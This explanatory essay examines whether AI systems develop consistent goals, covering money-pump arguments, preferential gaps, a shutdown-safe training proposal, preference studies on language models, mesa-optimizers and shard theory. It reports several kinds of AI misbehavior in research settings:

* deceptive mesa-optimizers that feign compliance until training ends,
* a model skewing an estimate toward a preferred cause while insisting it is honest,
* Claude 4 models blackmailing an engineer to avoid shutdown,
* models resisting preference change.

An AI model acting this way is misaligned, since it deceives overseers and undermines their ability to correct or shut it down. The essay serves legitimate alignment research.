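John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John won't let anchovy replace mushroom, and David won't let pepperoni replace anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. John's concessions would shift probability from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would shift it from anchovy to pepperoni. They can set the two probabilities so that the chance of anchovy stays the same and some of mushroom's probability moves to pepperoni. If 10 percentage points move, and each man values pepperoni 1 unit more than mushroom, each gains 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in expected utility.

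Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. They also list several weaknesses in their argument. For instance, the system's two subagents might disagree about which offers are likely, and it is odd that the subagents think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Thornley replies that if John and David know that accepting anchovy will bring an offer of pepperoni, they can compare whole plans and accept both swaps without a contract. If they can't look ahead, they won't know what they missed, so they have no reason to change.

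That leaves a shortsighted agent shaped by something that takes account of later results, such as a designer or gradient descent. Thornley grants that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid. But he shows that filling a gap doesn't always help. Suppose that in half of cases, choosing B leads to a later offer of an improved A, and in the other half, choosing A leads to a later offer of an improved B. An agent that chooses A with probability *p* misses an improvement with probability

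0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

Training the agent always to choose A, or always B, changes *p* but not the result. If the first case comes up 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces the chance of a miss to 40%. To do better, the agent has to look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can leave its preferences incomplete.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalizes this defense. He gives a rule for choosing between plans and proves that an agent following it never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed, even when chance affects the results. He then considers whether such an agent's past choices would restrict it until it behaved as if its preferences were complete. His example is a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone towards the water.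 Petersen also proves limits on how much past choices can restrict the agent when options appear that it hadn't thought of.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen had only moved the narrowing to the start, when the agent picks its plan. The objection is fair if we observe only one run, since a utility maximizer could have done the same things. But people run the same AI system many times. If it chooses the hay on some runs and the water on others, and adding a little hay doesn't change this, it still has a preferential gap between the two.

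Gaps in preferences make gambles harder to evaluate. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and we add a dollar to the first box. Both boxes give the same chances of egg and album, so the first looks better. Yet however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between what the two boxes contain. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it should prefer the box with the dollar. An agent that chose the other box would turn down a better set of chances, but it wouldn't accept a guaranteed loss.

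### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation at all

All these arguments assume that a capable AI won't be open to exploitation. Bales doubts this too. Someone can pump money out of an AI only if they know about the flaw in its preferences, want to use it, and have the right things to trade. If the AI never meets such a person, it loses nothing from the flaw. Perfectly consistent preferences also wouldn't protect the AI against fraud, threats, or a trader who knows more about the stock market.

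Removing every inconsistency also takes computing power, and effort that developers could spend on improving the AI in other ways. Bales adds another drawback, which arises if an AI with circular preferences designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of those preferences. If it prefers A to C, it might pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would see as paying to make things worse.

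Bales also points to organizations that survive despite such flaws. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each member's preferences are consistent, yet boards in competitive markets still vote this way. He concludes that developers' efforts will probably push AI partway towards expected utility maximization, especially in situations that come up often or where exploitation is a real danger.

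His point about the absence of exploiters is stronger against money-pump arguments than against arguments from ordinary waste, such as a coding agent repeatedly making and undoing the same change. Training can correct this waste without filling every gap in the agent's preferences, because an agent can have such gaps and still waste nothing.

### Gaps and safety

Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build AI that doesn't resist being switched off. His paper *The shutdown problem* (2024) presents a theorem that shows why building such AI is difficult. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the theorem covers agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button and that care only about the results, not about influencing the button itself. Given some assumptions about consistency, such an agent acts on whatever preference it has between the results. Many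 agents could achieve more by staying on, so they would try to prevent the shutdown.

Thornley's remedy is to train the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A cleaning robot trained this way would rather clean four rooms in an hour than three, but it would have a preference gap between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. This means it would prefer neither, and adding a clean room to one of them wouldn't change that. If the robot were indifferent instead, one extra clean room in the longer run would give it a reason to stop people from pressing its off button. Thornley and colleagues have developed a reward scheme for training agents to behave like this.

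The robot is safer because of where the gap in its preferences is. Suppose instead that an AI can't rank paperclips against staples but always prefers more of both. It isn't an expected utility maximizer, and if it follows Thornley's policy, no one can pump money out of it. But it would still prefer to stay switched on and to control the world's steel, because each would let it make more paperclips and more staples.

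## Whether greater capability makes preferences more consistent

The theorems do not settle whether real AI systems will have consistent preferences. People who worry about AI risk can rely on the weaker claim that if inconsistency leaves an AI worse off, whatever shapes that AI will tend to remove it. More capable systems should then be more consistent. Since 2025, several groups have tested this prediction on language models.

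### How inconsistency gets removed

Katja Grace made the case in 2021, in the AI Impacts post that compares circular trades to a return ticket. She agrees with Shah that any behavior fits some utility function, but argues that whether a system is consistent depends on what happens inside it, not on whether an outsider can find a function that fits. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying themselves, while the other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

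Her example of an inconsistent AI is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and only weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

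Grace describes three ways the change could happen. The AI might notice the waste and revise its own preferences, its makers or a selection process might revise them, or more consistent rivals might beat it. She works out only the first and expects the others to be similar. For neural networks, the second seems the most direct, because gradient descent can remove waste that lowers the score even if the network never notices it.

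Grace expects an agent that reforms its preferences to become more forceful. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing what it has just done, and it would get further if it stuck with any one of them. She also expects the agent's new preferences to stay close to its old ones. She thinks a creature with no preference about buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of exactly 12 than to come to prefer some elaborate sequence of purchases. She therefore doubts that reform would often produce anything like Shah's twitching robot.

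The red balls example doesn't fit Grace's argument well, because the creature in it has a preferential gap, and Thornley's policy would let it keep that gap without wasting anything. The argument works better for a creature that buys red balls at 15 and sells them at 10.

The argument doesn't favor one goal over another. An assistant whose goal is to save its user money will get better at that, just as one whose goal is to make paperclips will get better at making them. Grace concludes that the push leads "at least weakly toward risk", since a forceful agent does more damage if its goals are wrong. How much more damage it does depends on the preferences it started with.

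### How strong the push must be

Grace says we don't know how strong these forces are, and that an incentive for something doesn't mean it will happen. Bales points out that fixing an inconsistency also has a cost. Suppose a flaw wastes $1 on one task in a hundred, and removing it takes $1,000 of extra training. Removing it would lose money over 10,000 tasks, where the flaw wastes only $100, but save money over a million, where it wastes $10,000. So we should expect training to remove common and expensive inconsistencies first, and perhaps never to remove the rare ones.

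The paperclip argument needs more than this. It needs an AI that pursues the same thing in every setting, and waste within each setting creates no pressure for that. Grace mentions a creature that values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. It feels no pressure from within, because a Tuesday ball can simply be a different good. The pressure comes from outside, from an owner who has just refused to pay 13 and finds that the AI has paid 15. In other words, somebody has to lose from the difference and be able to trace the loss. A company that trains a model on coding and on medical advice, and scores them separately, might never find out that the model pursues unrelated things in the two. (Whether conflicting drives inside one system would in time settle into a single goal is a further question.)

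### Whether large effects need a single direction

Another argument infers consistency from the size of an AI's effects. An agent can change the world a great deal only if its actions add up, which requires them to push in roughly the same direction. So the more an agent achieves, the argument goes, the closer its behavior must be to maximizing some utility function.

A simple model shows what is right about this. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 steps of equal size, each of them forward or backward. If it picks the direction at random, it will typically end up about √10,000 = 100 steps from where it began. If it always goes forward, it ends up 10,000 steps away. But if it goes forward 60% of the time, we should expect it to get

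10,000 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2,000 steps

from the start, which is twenty times as far as the random walker, even though two steps in every five go the wrong way. Large effects do require a lean in some direction, but a system can have that lean and still contradict itself constantly.

Actions can also add up to an effect that nobody is aiming for. Millions of drivers heading to different places collectively warm the climate. If we described them as maximizing carbon dioxide, we would wrongly predict that they leave their engines running after they arrive.

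Humans are a counterexample to both arguments. We have become powerful enough to change the climate, yet most of us still make inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment. Grace concedes that any forces toward consistency haven't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that other forces may have pushed the opposite way, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. But she is wary of drawing conclusions about machines, because computers have quickly come to do things that took human evolution and culture that long. Engineers can also retrain a network, while people have little control over how their brains work.

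Human power may still depend partly on consistency. Someone who has inconsistent preferences about lotteries may spend ten years building one bridge, and the bridge will stand only if the parts of the work fit together. The human case is evidence against the idea that power requires consistent preferences about everything, but not against the idea that each large project requires a fairly steady aim while it lasts.

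### Forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether more capable language models have more consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, usually asking each question ten times and swapping the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used software to pick the ones likely to be most informative.

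They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility seems to wobble from one question to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the standard normal curve that turns a distance into a probability. If a kayak has average utility 1 and a horse 0, and both have variance 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues checked how well the fitted numbers predicted choices that they had left out of the fitting.

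The predictions got better as models got more capable, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Random answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes. That matters because a model could rank all 500 outcomes without any circles and still violate independence, as people do in the Allais experiment.

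The study therefore supports the prediction that capability brings consistency. It also gives some evidence about which preferences more capable models have. The researchers labeled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. More capable models tended to be more strongly against gaining power by coercion, with exceptions, but their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't change with capability. We'd expect this if consistency and the choice of goal are separate. Less reassuringly, more capable models were also less willing to accept futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts something like this, but Mazeika and colleagues note that they didn't observe any model resisting such a change.

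The forced choice also limits what the study can show about completeness. Larger models chose more decisively, which the researchers took as a sign of emerging completeness. But a model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes could be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. Only a test that slightly improves one of the outcomes could distinguish the two.

### Changing the question

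If the fitted utilities describe something in the model, they should stay similar when the question changes in form but not in meaning. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming material. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

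The most widely noticed finding in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by nationality, trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries over others, as before. When a fifth option, "No preference", was added, it chose that option in every comparison.

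It is unclear which answer reflects GPT-4o's real preference. GPT-4o may have learned that "No preference" is the respectable answer about nationality, in which case the forced choice reveals a bias that the neutral option hides. Or the forced choice may make a trivial lean look like a moral ranking, just as a person made to choose between two identical pots of money might always take the left one. Neither scale measures how GPT-4o would allocate medicine. Khan and colleagues also computed average ratings, not exchange rates, and ran this comparison on only one model.

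Their other experiments covered five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. When they reversed the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asked for a number instead of a worded answer, the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before they compared job applicants' cover letters could also change which style of letter they favored. These questions were about attitudes and cultural style, where a model may have weaker preferences than it does when choosing between a kayak and an asteroid.

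The order of the options affects newer models' choices too. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose between two questions to answer, or between two tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. On the questions, more capable models again had fewer circular preferences. The correlation between capability and the rate of circular preferences was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

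But some models, mostly weaker ones, strongly favored whichever option came first or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues dropped those models, the correlation for questions weakened slightly, to −0.60, and a test using only the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. The correlation for the work tasks weakened to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models left.

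The two research groups interpret the habit differently. Mazeika and colleagues think a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference in the only way the format allows. They found that counting such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. Wang and colleagues prefer to leave the biased models in because they consider circular choices inconsistent whatever causes them. The first approach seems more useful for the paperclip argument, because a model that stops favoring the first option has got better at answering questions but hasn't necessarily come closer to having a single goal.

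### From choices to actions

A model's ranking of outcomes matters for safety only if it affects what the model does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that stated preferences often diverge from behavior, in language models as in people. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step toward testing this link by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these answers were still stated preferences rather than behavior.

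Wang and colleagues went further by making models act on their choices. A model had to answer the question it picked or begin the task it picked. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Giving the choices consequences is an improvement, but the models were still choosing between two labeled options. The study doesn't show that a model would try to avoid alphabetizing if nobody had offered it an alternative.

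Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for that kind of motivation in seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low. A panel of other models compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

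| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. An expected utility maximizer with the fitted utilities would have tried harder when it had more to gain, and the second row shows that the models could have tried harder. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

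The last row complicates this, because the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so the outcome had some effect on their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to oppose them. The worse work may therefore reflect a learned reluctance to help with harm, which ranking religions or animal species wouldn't trigger. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models of the time because of the cost.

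*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did test some of those, including Claude Opus 4.8, and found that preferences influenced behavior. In one experiment, models estimated the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above some threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round. Most models' estimates shifted towards whichever side helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 kept revising its figure downward until it fell below the threshold, while repeatedly saying the estimate was honest.

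In another experiment, Betley and colleagues compared what models said they liked with what they did. They asked models to rate leisure activities and, in a separate conversation, to pick one of two at random for a user who couldn't decide. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher. In an exploratory test, agents also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient.

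It is hard to say why Betley and colleagues found an effect where Zhou and Ackerman found none. They tested different models, and capability may explain some of the difference. The tasks also differed. Nudging an estimate past a threshold directly produces the preferred result, whereas writing a better essay only improves the odds of winning a contest. Betley and colleagues do not assume that a model pursues the same values in other contexts, and many of the biases they measured were small.

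Single utility functions have so far done worst when preferences measured in one context are used to predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences measured with standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks don't consistently account for behavior in strategic games.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found something similar in medical decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and had them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They also asked separately for the probability *p* that the patient was ill. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. Then the expected costs are

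diagnose: (1 − *p*) × 1  
rule out: *p* × 4  
defer: 0.5

At *p* = 0.3 these come to 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so a model with these costs should defer. At *p* = 0.6 they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose. Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs that best explained the models' decisions, then counted how many decisions those costs correctly predicted. They also counted how many the models' self-reported costs correctly predicted.

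| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |

The models' own accounts of their preferences predicted their decisions poorly. The fitted costs of deferring did better, partly because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a very low cost easily explains. More reasoning didn't make GPT-5 more consistent when it had to judge the probability itself.

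When the prompt included the probability, GPT-5 on high reasoning and DeepSeek R1 behaved almost exactly like expected utility maximizers, but the preferences that explained their decisions had changed. An agent with a fixed utility function would use the new information to update its beliefs about the patient, and would care just as much as before about missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals. These models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake, simply because the prompt now contained a number.

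## How training could form drives that depend on the situation

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed how they weighed missed illnesses against false alarms when the prompt included a probability. We can't tell from choices alone whether such a model has one goal that it applies badly or several drives that different prompts activate. That depends on what training has built inside the network. Researchers have proposed that it could be a learned measure of success that a planner uses, a single objective that the network itself searches for ways to achieve, or several drives that are each active only in certain situations.

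### A learned measure of success

In 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher working with the AI safety company Conjecture, asked what it would take to build the traditional paperclip machine. That machine is a fixed-goal wrapper, an outermost control loop that directs all of an AI's abilities towards one unchanging final goal. On each pass, the loop estimates the state of the world, generates many plans, predicts each plan's outcome, scores the outcomes with its utility function and carries out the plan with the highest score. The utility function has to work from the start on any future the machine might predict.

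Millidge doubts that anyone could write such a function. If it counts the paperclips in the camera image, the count falls whenever the machine looks away, so the machine does best to keep staring at the ones it has. If it takes the count from the machine's internal picture of the world, the programmers need to know in advance how a superintelligence will represent paperclips. The function could also break when the machine learns new physics and reorganizes that picture. Millidge admits that this doesn't prove the task impossible. Chess and Go avoid these problems because their rules define winning and never change.

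He concludes that engineers will have to let an AI learn its utility function from examples, as it learns everything else. A learned function can be explicit without being fixed, since new examples can correct or spoil it after people start using the AI.

The function will also contain errors, and a planner tends to find them. Suppose the planner considers a million plans, and the function gives one in every 100,000 a wildly inflated score. About ten bad plans will then outscore all the good ones, and the planner will pick one of them. Millidge expects this to produce muddled actions, so that the quality of the learned function limits how effectively the AI can pursue any goal. A commenter on his post replied that a planner with a mistaken function is still maximizing something, and could pursue a bizarre goal very competently. That seems right if the errors all favor the same outcome, as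 when the function counts any bent wire as a paperclip. But if the function scores nearly identical futures very differently, the AI might pursue a different outcome each time it replans.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, roughly consists of a search procedure that consults a network trained to estimate who is winning. Ordinary chatbots don't work this way. Companies often train them using a learned model of which answers people prefer, but the finished chatbot doesn't consult that model when it answers.

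### An optimizer inside the network

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what would happen if training produced both a planner and its goal inside a network. They called the result a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the model's search happens one level below the gradient descent that trained it.

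A network trained to get through ten mazes can store ten routes. If it has to get through millions, it will do better with a general method of finding routes and a target to look for. Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks and a bias towards compact solutions both make training more likely to produce this kind of search. But training only checks how well the network does in the training mazes. If every exit there has a green door, a network that looks for exits and one that looks for green doors get the same score, so training could produce either.

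This proposal is the closest of the three to the traditional maximizer, and it fills in part of Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story. Hubinger and colleagues also described the conditions under which a mesa-optimizer would have reason to deceive its trainers. Its objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, it must understand that training could change that objective, and it must expect training to end. It then does best by giving the trainers what they want until training ends. This is the treacherous turn Bostrom described, except that the AI's goal formed during training instead of being written by a programmer.

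Hubinger now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones.

### What reward does to a network

A network could also score well without any internal search, by learning many habits that together cover the situations it meets in training. The case for this view starts from AI researcher Alex Turner's 2022 argument that reward is not what a trained system optimizes for. Turner described reward as a tool for reshaping the system, whereas people often picture it as a treat that the system learns to want.

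The simplest training rule of this kind shows what he meant. After the network takes an action, each parameter θ changes by

Δθ = α × R × ∂ log π(*a* | *s*) / ∂θ

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave to that action, R is the reward and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The reward only scales the change. A positive reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and the network needs no representation of the reward for this to work.

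Take a toy network that decides whether to reach out and grab. It does so with probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where

*z* = *w*₁ × (juice in view) + *w*₂ × (in the kitchen)

and each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Both weights start at 0, so the network reaches out half the time. Once, in the kitchen with juice in view, it reaches out and gets a reward of 1. If α is 1, the rule raises each weight by 1 − *p* = 0.5.

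| Situation | *z* after the reward | Chance of reaching out |
|---|---|---|
| Juice in the kitchen | 1 | 73% |
| Juice in the garden | 0.5 | 62% |
| Kitchen without juice | 0.5 | 62% |
| Garden without juice | 0 | 50% |

The new habit is strongest in the situation where the reward came, weaker in situations that share only one of its features, and absent elsewhere. The reward also doesn't determine whether the habit is tied to juice or to kitchens.

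Turner's example was an AI that puts trash in a bin and gets a reward when a person then presses a button. The AI's computations at that moment are about trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those. It doesn't follow that the AI wants anyone to press the button. But this argument doesn't cover a planner that looks for whatever a learned reward model scores highly. And if a network already represents the button and that representation helps produce a rewarded action, training could strengthen an interest in the button too.

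### From a sip of juice to a plan

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, which they proposed in 2022 as an account of how human values form. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain situations. Turner and Pope assume that the fine wiring of most of the brain starts out random, that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that it strengthens thoughts that lead to reward.

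"The shard theory of human values" uses the example of a baby with an inborn circuit that produces a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and drink from it. Credit assignment, the process that determines which computations a reward strengthens, reinforces the ones that led her to the juice, such as moving her arm when she sees a pouch in front of her. This makes her more likely to grab the next pouch she sees there. At this stage she has only a reflex, so a pouch behind her back doesn't affect what she does.

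Later, she learns to keep track of things she can't see. One day she happens to turn around when she knows there is juice behind her, and the old reflex gets her the juice. The reward now also strengthens the tendency to turn around when she thinks juice is behind her. After many episodes like this, the reflex has grown into a group of related tendencies that draw on her picture of the world and lead her to juice from many starting points. Pope and Turner call this the juice shard.

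Other rewards produce other shards. With juice on one side and a friendly adult on the other, the baby could keep turning back and forth and reach neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to penalize this dithering. As her brain gets better at predicting the results of her movements, she develops a simple planner that settles on one course of action. Pope and Turner describe the shards as "bidding" on plans, meaning only that each shard affects the chance that the planner picks a given plan. A shard has more effect in situations like those that shaped it.

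Suppose that when the pouch is in view, the juice shard adds 3 points to a plan that ends with juice, but when it isn't, the shard adds only 1. Another shard always adds 2 points to a plan that ends with a hug. The baby chooses the juice if she can see the pouch and the hug if she can't. A utility function that depends only on whether she ends up with juice or a hug can't represent both choices.

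Pope and Turner argue that the shard steers towards juice, not towards the feeling of reward, because the idea of juice was part of the computations that the reward strengthened. An adult who loved juice might therefore refuse a wire in her brain that would stimulate the reward circuit, because she would expect to drink less juice. They grant that some people also come to value rewarding experiences for their own sake.

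Proponents of shard theory cite everyday behavior as support. For example, some people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket so that they won't be tempted. An expected utility maximizer with fixed weights for sweets and health could walk down the aisle and then decide whether to buy any. Avoiding the aisle makes sense if the sight of sweets activates one shard, or drive, and other shards plan ahead to prevent that. Pope has also described a system's values as a continuous distribution that shifts with the situation, which suggests that even a list of separate shards is too simple. The system would then have no single real goal to find.

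It is unclear how well the theory carries over from babies to AI. Critics of the account of human values pointed to twin studies in which about half of the differences in personality are heritable. Its defenders replied that genes could affect how people learn without specifying what they value. This dispute matters less for neural networks, which start out roughly random. But a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it gets its first reward, so it already has concepts of rewards, tests and graders that its learning could attach to, while the baby had no concept of a sugar circuit.

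### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Turner and several colleagues looked for shards in a real network in 2023. Another group had trained it to steer a mouse through small picture mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so the rewards could have trained the network to seek either the cheese or that corner. Turner and his colleagues then gave the network mazes with the cheese in other places.

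Sometimes the mouse went to the cheese, and sometimes it passed the turning and ran on to the corner. The researchers focused on the square where the two routes split. The mouse was more likely to turn towards the cheese if the cheese was close to that square, and straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the length of the path. Straight-line distance should make no difference to a mouse that is simply searching for a route to the cheese, because it can't walk through walls.

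They also edited the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from each picture, without retraining it. They recorded the activations for the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse often went to the corner as if the cheese weren't there. The researchers also found eleven grids of activations, laid out like the maze, that tracked the cheese's location. They could draw the mouse to a square with no cheese by raising a single number in one of these grids, though this worked better for some squares than others.

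A utility function with points for the cheese and points for the corner could explain many of the mouse's choices. But by editing the network, the researchers also found that the pull towards the cheese had its own mechanism, which they could weaken while the pull towards the corner remained, as shard theory would predict. However, the network had only a few million parameters, and its task involved no long-term projects.

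The editing method turned out to matter more than the mouse experiment. Later in 2023, Turner and others changed the tone of a language model's text by adding the difference between its activations for "love" and "hate" as it wrote. Steering of this kind is now a common research tool, and safety teams also read activations to find what a model's text leaves out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as a growing need at Anthropic because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. None of this work depends on shard theory being true, since a direction in the activations can control a behavior regardless of what process put it there.

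### How widely trained character spreads

Attempts to change how language models behave provide better evidence on whether learned drives depend on the situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests where they worked as autonomous agents. In one test, some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was that safety training had consisted mostly of chat conversations. That had been enough for models used for chatting, but it didn't carry over well to models that could act through software tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the test called the AI something other than Claude.

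They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, with the AI behaving well in every one. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with more of this data to about 1%. Then they tried training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These looked much less like the tests, but they achieved the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did better in a separate, broader audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

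Training a model on close copies of a test can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

Shard theory easily explains a fix that works only near the training examples. It has more difficulty explaining the result from the advice conversations, which had the largest effect per example even though they looked least like the test. The network may well represent the advice conversations and the test similarly, since both involve weighing a goal against a rule. But the theory gives no way to predict which situations a network will represent similarly, so it could have explained the opposite result too.

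Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found another pattern that is awkward for a simple story about rewards and habits. They studied traits that Google's Gemini models pick up when they learn to imitate responses written by an earlier "teacher" model. Removing certain small sets of prompts from the training data didn't get rid of blackmail in the same kind of test, or of a tendency to be confused about the date. Keeping those prompts but having a different teacher answer them did. The baby's love of juice came from recognizable episodes with juice, whereas these traits seem to have passed to the new model through examples that didn't obviously display them. (Gemini was imitating here, not learning from reward, so the mechanism may differ.)

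One explanation Engels and Nanda consider is that training picks out a character, the sort of assistant that would have given the responses in the data. This would also explain why training on reasons worked better than training on good behavior alone in the Claude experiments. A person can refuse to blackmail someone for many reasons, including fear of getting caught, so hearing their reasons narrows down what sort of person they are.

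If training does select a character, it doesn't do so reliably. Seven months after the advice experiments, Lindsey reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also noticed that their models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe.

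A model can behave differently in different settings without having different drives. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) examined 300,000 conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary with the model and the language. Some variation is intentional, because Anthropic wants Claude to apply its values in a way that fits the context. A doctor who is blunt with colleagues and gentle with patients may have the same goal in both settings. To find separate drives, researchers need cases where a model protects something in one setting and gives it up in another. The blackmail tests come closer to this, because the models blackmailed an engineer even though they had learned not to help users commit blackmail.

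### What counts as a shard

Readers of the original proposal asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether a neuron can move between shards, but the theory has no answer to either question. Pope and Turner describe a "family shard" as a convenient label for a mixed group of tendencies with a similar history, which needn't all steer towards the same outcome. One tendency might lead someone to make their family happy and another to make their mother proud.

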